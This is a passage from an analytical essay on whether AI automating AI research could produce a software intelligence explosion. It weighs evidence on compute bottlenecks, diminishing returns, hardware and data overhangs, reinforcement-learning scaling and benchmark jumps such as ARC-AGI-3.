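- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether humans or AI systems supply it.
- γ (gamma) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute matters relative to labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which sets how easily one input can replace the other.

At σ = 1 the exponents involve a division by zero, so F is given by the formula's limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ). As σ falls to 0, F approaches the smaller of the two inputs. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute if σ is above 1, but fixed compute caps research effort if σ is below 1.

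Suppose the two weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and research labour rises from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 1, research effort rises to 1^0.5 × 100^0.5 = 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponents become −1, so effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. At an elasticity of 0, effort doesn't rise. The table extends the example to a much larger workforce.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
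|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |

A second equation turns research effort into better methods:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the efficiency of current methods and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

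In an explosion, better methods (A) also increase research labor (L), because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive if φ + λ > 1. When σ = 1, the condition is φ + (1−γ)λ > 1, which is harder to meet. When σ is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so φ alone must exceed 1. They find such a high φ fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

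An elasticity of 1 is a less sharp boundary than this suggests, because the conditions describe growth without end. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.91 rules out endless acceleration but still allows research effort to rise a thousandfold.

### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company should therefore increase its compute per employee by σ percent, where σ is the elasticity. They estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

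The alternative version of the model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Each such experiment takes more compute as those models grow. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

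The two versions give different results because they use different prices, which moved in opposite directions relative to wages. In the first, compute became much cheaper, and companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. Buyers respond this way when one input can replace another. In the second, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so fast. On this view, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because more staff couldn't replace it.

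It is hard to choose between the two versions. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the version with near-frontier experiments depends more heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

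The ratio may also be far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. An error in the ratio could distort both estimates if the ratio changed over the decade, but not if it stayed constant.

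Even the higher estimate isn't secure. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way. That is just below the boundary, though with equal weights the ceiling would still be over 300 times the starting effort. Cunningham's group, which includes both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. That seems right, given that they cover four companies and involve so much guesswork.

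### Davidson's case that compute binds late

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that compute bottlenecks probably wouldn't slow an explosion until its late stages. He is answering sceptics who apply elasticities of substitution from other industries to AI research. Economists' estimates for labour and capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on the two inputs, that range would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. An estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing would limit it to five or six times.

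Davidson doubts that such estimates apply. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to invent processes that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

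The estimates also account for more workers but not for better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company.

These points weaken the evidence for a low ceiling, but Davidson's case for a high one rests mostly on judgment. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. He argues that they could optimise every part of the process, and that they would need only one of several routes to better AI to avoid the bottleneck. He admits that a sceptic could still accept a low maximum speed.

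Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. The exact value would matter little at first, since 100 times the labour would raise research effort 6 to 10 times. With 1,000 times the labour, the range is already 10 to 32 times, so the value starts to matter before the late stages. With 100,000 times the labour, the range is 20 to 316 times. Forethought reports that Davidson tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

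Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it allows experiments. If methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, and efficiency doesn't increase their number. Davidson answers that the world has been able to run fewer of these large experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If large experiments were the bottleneck, improvement in methods should have slowed over that time, and he sees no sign that it did.

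That is a good argument against an elasticity near zero if methods really kept improving at the same pace. Some of the measured improvement may have come from growth in compute instead.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the changes behind this figure. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that language models used before transformers. Adding published estimates for changes the researchers hadn't tested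 brought the total efficiency gain to a factor of about 76.

They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating the trend gives an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and about 350 times at 2023 levels.

A second change also brought larger gains at larger scales. Developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data, following a rule that researchers at OpenAI published in 2020. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla corrected this balance, which by 2023 improved computing efficiency by a factor of about 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues can explain a total efficiency gain of about 3,400 times, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

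These large numbers are extrapolations from experiments whose biggest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's large models. The totals also depend heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models. The finding that the transformer's lead grows with compute is more reliable than the exact size of that lead.

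If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, methods can appear to improve even when nobody invents anything. A company that trains the same type of transformer on more compute every year will measure rapid progress in methods relative to an LSTM, but none relative to the previous year's transformer. So some of the steady progress Davidson relies on could come from growing compute, and might stop if compute stopped growing.

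Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to illustrate how compute can limit the gains from better methods. In the formula, an AI's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because better methods help only until A equals T.

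Researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of smaller training runs, as many academic laboratories already do. This is plausible but hard to test, since no leading company has faced a long standstill in compute.

Even if its hardware stayed fixed, a company with today's largest clusters could benefit at once from a new method that works only at that scale. It would miss the extra gains that the method would have produced on bigger clusters.

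### How much compute past innovations needed

Inventing a method may take far less compute than using it well. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original publication. He then examined how many could still have been developed under a limit on compute.

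About half of the innovations would have been possible if no project could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A quarter needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically, and he expects researchers under a limit to find ways to manage with less.

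The real requirements may be higher, because published experiments leave out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirms an idea at full size. Requirements were also rising. Among the listed innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow progress.

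Barnett's conclusion seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who warn that limits on compute could slow progress in methods substantially. But Barnett counts inventions, while Gundlach's group measures how much compute those inventions save. The original transformer shows how both can be right. Its inventors used eight chips with about 1 percent of the capacity of eight H100s, so they could have invented it even under a strict hardware limit. Most of the benefit came later, when developers trained much larger transformers. A treaty that limited large training runs as well as experiments could therefore remove much of the value of inventions while barely reducing their number.

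Small experiments can also mislead. The transformer was clearly better than an LSTM even at small scale, so researchers with little compute could have noticed its advantage. But OpenAI's researchers got their rule for balancing model size and data wrong partly because their test models were too small, and the effect of the mistake became obvious only as models grew. Some future methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers limited to small experiments would probably reject them.

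A company attempting a software explosion would have far more compute than either of Barnett's limits allows. The compute that trained Grok 4 would be enough to repeat the published transformer experiments about 12 million times, but enough for only a handful of experiments near Grok 4's size. So compute seems more likely to limit the final testing of new methods than the search for them.

### Diminishing returns

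Even with unlimited experiments, progress could slow because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so in many fields it takes more and more effort to keep progress at the same rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improving AI systems would face the same problem, which gives reason to doubt that their progress would keep accelerating.

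The usual reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but the effect on progress depends on how quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares that rate with the growth of the AI workforce. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort makes AI 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then support 2.3 times as much research labour, so the next doubling of effort takes less time than the last, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7 times, so each doubling takes longer and progress slows.

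Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates whose central figures include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Diminishing returns therefore don't rule out an intelligence explosion, but the evidence is too weak to show that AI would overcome them.

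The bottleneck in compute also affects these estimates. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing the yearly growth in efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the yearly growth in research staff (0.86). But those researchers also had more compute for experiments each year. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and assume that total effort triples every year (1.10 on the same scale). Dividing 0.92 by 1.10 gives 0.84, below the threshold. If growing compute contributed to past progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than one would expect from r.

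Tadepalli adds a condition that simpler models leave out. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, as well as doing its existing tasks more efficiently, because otherwise the tasks that only humans can do will limit progress. He estimates how fast this share grows from how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks, and the growth usually looks fast enough. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of his simulations. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of them, though he says this isn't the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't settle how far better methods can replace computing power.

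Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when methods become 2.7 times as efficient. For progress to sustain itself, a 6.5-point rise must in turn multiply research productivity by about 2.7, or roughly 15 percent per point.

Cunningham's group estimates the productivity gain per index point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain was about 9 percent per point. The group thinks the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean a gain of only 2 to 4 percent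 per point.

The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on methods improving threefold a year, about as fast as research effort grows. If they improve tenfold, as Ho guesses, and effort grows no faster, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. The gain per point also appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

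Some evidence suggests that current AI systems run out of good ideas quickly. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while human researchers kept finding more. An intelligence explosion would need AI systems that can keep finding improvements for much longer.

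### Room for growth in methods, chip design and chip production

If better methods can't replace enough compute, AI might still speed up the supply of compute. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops and estimates how far each could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that this loop accelerates on its own | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
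|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | about three months to train a new model | about 50% | 12 to 13 |
| Chip design | many months to produce new chips | about 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | 5 |

The odds apply only if AI has taken over all the relevant work and regulation and conflict don't interfere. In chip production, taking over all the work would require robots that can do everything from mining to running factories. Shortages of power or memory could also slow production.

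The estimate for methods is a range because the summary gives 13 orders of magnitude and the main text gives 12. Five of the 12 would come from matching human learning efficiency, since Forethought assumes that training the first AI at the level of top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP, while a human learns with about 10^24. The other seven would come from going beyond the brain's efficiency and are very uncertain. The total depends on when human-level AI arrives. If the first such system needed only 10^27 FLOP, methods would already be closer to the brain's efficiency, and the same reasoning would leave about ten orders of magnitude.

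Current types of chip could provide about two of the six orders of magnitude for chip design. The rest would require chips that operate close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The five orders of magnitude for chip production assume that the energy comes from Earth. Capturing all the sun's output would add another nine.

How quickly AI could improve its methods depends on more than how much room for improvement remains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that the time needed to develop each new model limits acceleration, even if research becomes extremely fast. Suppose every small gain in ability leads to a gain twice as large in the next generation of models. If a generation takes three months, the effect of the original gain can double at most once every three months, however many researchers there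 are. Faster growth would require shorter training runs or improvements that don't involve training a new model.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute therefore affects which loop matters most. If labour replaces compute easily, methods could improve by many orders of magnitude before anyone builds another chip factory. If it doesn't, progress would slow early while hardware is fixed, and then depend on the supply of new chips. Forethought considers both plausible. In one of its scenarios, methods improve by at least six orders of magnitude within months. In another, they improve rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slow down, and growth resumes only as AI speeds up the design and production of chips.

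Forethought uses an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three orders of magnitude equal about three years of ordinary progress, and six equal about six years. Neither gain would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, even if it happened overnight, but six years of progress in a few months would leave people very little time to adapt.

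## Evidence of computing power waiting for better methods

Nobody can tell how much unused compute is available for a method that hasn't been discovered, because nobody knows how much compute the method will need. Once it is discovered, researchers can run it on older hardware to see what it would have achieved. Chess is well suited to this test because programs from different decades can play one another.

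### Chess programs on old and new computers

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its algorithms were simple by today's standards, and its strength came from 480 special-purpose chess chips. The August 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment on how early a computer could have played that well with better software.

The experimenter had Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, play about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. The experimenter imitated old computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine in a game, then used published speed tests to work out which processors could have examined that many in tournament time. The resulting dates could be wrong by up to two years.

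On 2019 hardware, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 on hardware running at 68 million instructions per second. Intel's 486 processor ran at 70 million in 1994, so an ordinary desktop computer running it could have played at champion level three years before Deep Blue's win.

The lead is longer when measured against the programs that people ran on desktop computers at the time. The experimenter estimates slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The lower end of that range seems safer, because Moore's law gives a factor of about 100 over ten years, and one reader of the graph estimated a factor of only about 30 for programs from around 2000.

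The experiment also overstates how well Stockfish would have played on the old machines. It gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. It also relied on a modern processor, which examines about 47 positions per million instructions, while a 1990s Pentium examined about 20. Correcting for both would move the estimated date of champion-level play back by up to two and a half years, to about 1996. That is still before Deep Blue's win, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the dates.

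The same experimenter tried the reverse in 2021, after the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked how an old program would do on a new computer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* first tested Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a recent version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result couldn't show how far behind it was. The experimenter then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well.

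Good desktop processors had become only about eight times as fast in those eight years. At that pace, hardware fast enough for the 2013 program to match the 2021 program would not have arrived until about 2026. The eightfold speed-up accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the rating gap, depending on the ratings used, and better algorithms account for the rest. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split might differ in longer games.

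These experiments show what old computers could have run, but they can't show that anyone could have written the program at the time. Stockfish's developers test new versions by playing them against old ones, and it takes thousands of games to detect a small improvement. Modern computers can play those games quickly. Stockfish's strength on a 486 therefore depends partly on the computing power used to develop it.

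The problem is worse for neural networks, which take far more compute to train than to run. The transformer's advantage also shrinks in small models, so running today's methods on 2012 computers would probably reveal a smaller overhang for language models than for chess.

Even in chess, the overhang didn't lead to a large jump. Ratings rose steadily for decades, apart from the modest jump to Deep Rybka 3. One commenter on the 2020 post described the advances since Deep Blue as fairly small, chess-specific tricks. Each trick used a little of the spare compute, so the surplus never became available all at once. The commenter added that an overhang in 1997 doesn't imply that one exists today, because programmers may have found nearly the best way to play chess.

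### How reinforcement learning caught up with pre-training

With reasoning models, a more recent case, companies could move existing compute to a new method very quickly. A language model first learns to predict text, which is called pre-training. A reasoning model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, receives a score for each answer, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

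In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in mid-2023 his team got the first results that made it confident of scaling the training used for reasoning models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and it was much better at mathematics and science than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to the new method, since o1 didn't use much more training compute.

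Reinforcement learning needed little of the compute that companies already had for pre-training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as many chip hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025) puts reinforcement learning compute at about 20 percent of pre-training compute for the related model DeepSeek-R1 and below 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

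If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9 percent, and increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. A company can therefore scale up this new method much faster than it can buy chips, until the method takes up a large part of its compute.

Epoch AI worked out how long this could last. OpenAI's second major reasoning model, o3, came four months after o1 and used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training. If increases of that size continued, reasoning training would be as large as the biggest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute as a whole, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year at the time. The catch-up time, in years, is:

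time = log(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ log(yearly growth of reinforcement learning ÷ yearly growth of total compute)

Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold growth a year, or 250 times the growth of the total. At that rate, the catch-up takes ten months from a starting share of 1 percent, seven months from 3.75 percent, and under four months from 20 percent. Public estimates of the starting share differ widely, but the catch-up is fairly short under all of them.

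At least one company seems to have got there sooner. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, two months after Epoch AI's essay. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company said it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its previous model, Grok 3. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that this equalled the compute for pre-training. The two may have been equal only in chip time, though, and chips usually do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate long answers.

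Evidence from 2026 is less direct. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports Scale AI's statement that more than half of its training work now involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI supplies training data to several large developers, and these figures describe its own work rather than anyone's use of compute.

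Some developers still get large gains from small budgets. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's models, states that reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. During that training, the model's score on a coding benchmark rose steadily from 58.4 to 72.6.

Equal spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning may not be the best split. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different splits on small models that learned chess. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent of all training compute for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so their best share could be much higher, but the experiment can't show where the rise ends.

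Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that the easy gains from reinforcement learning will soon run out. From OpenAI's published results, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much compute when it answers. That increase would take 16 months if compute for reinforcement learning grew 1,000-fold a year, but more than six years if it grew fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind Ord's estimate are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

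Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trend lines on four measures of ability. On three of them, the line that fit best had a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

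The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. It also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of letting models reason for longer, because companies introduced both within a few months of each other.

If the speed-up had come only from reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training in compute, it should have faded once the two were level. Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown through September 2026. One possible reason is that pre-training began to improve again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, discusses figures that OpenAI published on how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. Except for the unusually large GPT-4.5, the models hardly improved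 in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They then improved quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

Newer models may also be able to use compute that older ones would have wasted. Tillman (2026) notes in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving as they use more compute on a task, even beyond the most they used on any one task in training. A company with such a model can use spare chips to get better answers without further training.

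A lot of compute is outside the leading companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI could take over all the world's AI compute, it would have about seven to ten times as much as it used then. But other customers are already using the rest, so a company with a better method would have to outbid them.

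### Why one benchmark can jump while the average climbs steadily

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation that puts an AI in unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. Humans can solve all the games. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent by the foundation's revised figures. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the next records as 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

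Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose much less. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162, only four points below Astra, although Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was eight times as high.

Part of the difference comes from how ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level that the AI completes:

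score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

Halving the number of actions an AI needs quadruples its score. An AI that needs four times as many actions as the human scores about 6 percent, and if it improves to needing only twice as many, it scores 25 percent.

A benchmark also tends to rise steeply when its tasks are about equally hard. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI uses a standard formula for the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b:

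chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 0.8, a model succeeds on a question 0.8 percent of the time when its ability is six points below the question's difficulty, 8 percent at three points below, 50 percent when the two are equal, and 92 percent at three points above. At 14 points a year, each three-point step takes about two and a half months. Most of the visible change in the score therefore happens within about five months, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

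ARC Prize saw something similar within individual games. Once a model worked out the rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a human, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. The Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so some are rising steeply while others have levelled off or barely started to rise.

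The test setup also affects a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games without any new training. ARC Prize's standard software had been deleting the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material.

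Here a supporting method released a small overhang. But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so the model's customers wouldn't have noticed a jump.

Astra scored 99.9 percent when ARC Prize tested it with OpenAI's own context management. On the same day, it scored 62.7 percent with the standard software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from a different setup. With OpenAI's setup, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to none.

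Some of the rise may also come from training aimed at this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. On a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with targeted training but don't prove it.

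By AI Impacts' measure, which counts a jump in years of earlier progress, even Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 was a small discontinuity. The record had risen by about 7.4 points a month between March and July. Astra added 32.5 points, or 4.4 months of progress at that rate, a little over a month after Opus 5, which put it about three months ahead of the trend. On an exponential trend, Astra's score was lower than expected. Neither trend is well established, since the benchmark was only six months old.

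AI Impacts argues that an important new ability should also cause a jump in broader measures people already track. The Capabilities Index shows no such jump for Astra, which counts against a large discontinuity in general ability. The index is less useful for predicting surprises. A company that decided in March 2026 that AI couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong by September, even though the index had risen at its usual pace.

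Mowshowitz quotes Pachocki describing a similar experience with mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model better at predicting text, the model began to produce groundbreaking results one after another. Pachocki thinks an equally sudden change is plausible in AI research. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that better text prediction was necessarily the cause, since many other things were improving at the same time. If Pachocki is right about AI research, a takeoff could begin while the index is still rising at its usual rate.

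## Limits in data, feedback and physical control

In most of the cases above, the surplus was compute and the missing input was a method. Data, test results, robots and electricity can also run short, and how much of each builds up while another input is missing depends on how easy it is to store. Text costs almost nothing to store, so decades of it had accumulated before any model could learn from it, but a factory that stands idle for a year can't make up the lost output later.

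### Text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor for training and allows for using the same text several times. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 5 percent of the estimated stock.

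A surplus this large could have caused a jump if a company had been able to use it all at once, but nobody had enough compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. Under the Chinchilla study's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the compute needs only twice the text. As a result, developers worked through the stock over several years, and progress was gradual. This removed most of Bostrom's content overhang.

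Forecasts of when the text will run out have changed as developers have found better ways to use it. In 2022 the same group predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality because it assumed that about half of them would be books, papers and other curated material. Later research found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Models also turned out to learn from several passes through the same text with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

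The 2024 forecast gave an 80 percent chance that developers would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how many tokens companies use per parameter. Many use more than the rule prescribes, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. At five times the prescribed ratio, the text would last until 2027, and at 100 times, it would have run out in 2025.

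More recent work suggests that the shortage has begun. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that web text grows 3 percent a year, while compute for pre-training grows fourfold. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes pre-training as entering a period in which developers use extra compute to train on recycled text, meaning text that is repeated, paraphrased or generated by another model. This fits the early part of the 2024 range, though it doesn't show that anyone has used the whole stock.

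More text, or more efficient use of it, would support growth for only a limited time. If compute grows fourfold a year, the demand for text doubles each year, so ten times as much text would cover a little over three more years. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a recipe that, with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited compute, matched the standard one using 5.17 times less text. That gain would cover about 2.4 years of growth. The test used less than a millionth of the full stock of text, so it is uncertain whether the gain would be as large for a frontier model.

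After running out of new text, developers could still make progress by training larger models on the text they already had. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would have with enough text. After that, the gains level off.

A shortage of text could also create a surplus of compute. If the shortage held pre-training back for three years while compute grew fourfold a year, companies would end up with 64 times the compute. A method that made text go eight times as far would then let them use all of it at once, causing a sudden jump in capability. But companies are unlikely to leave the compute idle that long. They have already moved a lot of it to reinforcement learning, and each small improvement in recycling text uses a little more.

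### Practice tasks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the companies that sell them such tasks. In one kind of task, a model has to fix a bug, and automatic tests check the result. In another, it has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a rental website.

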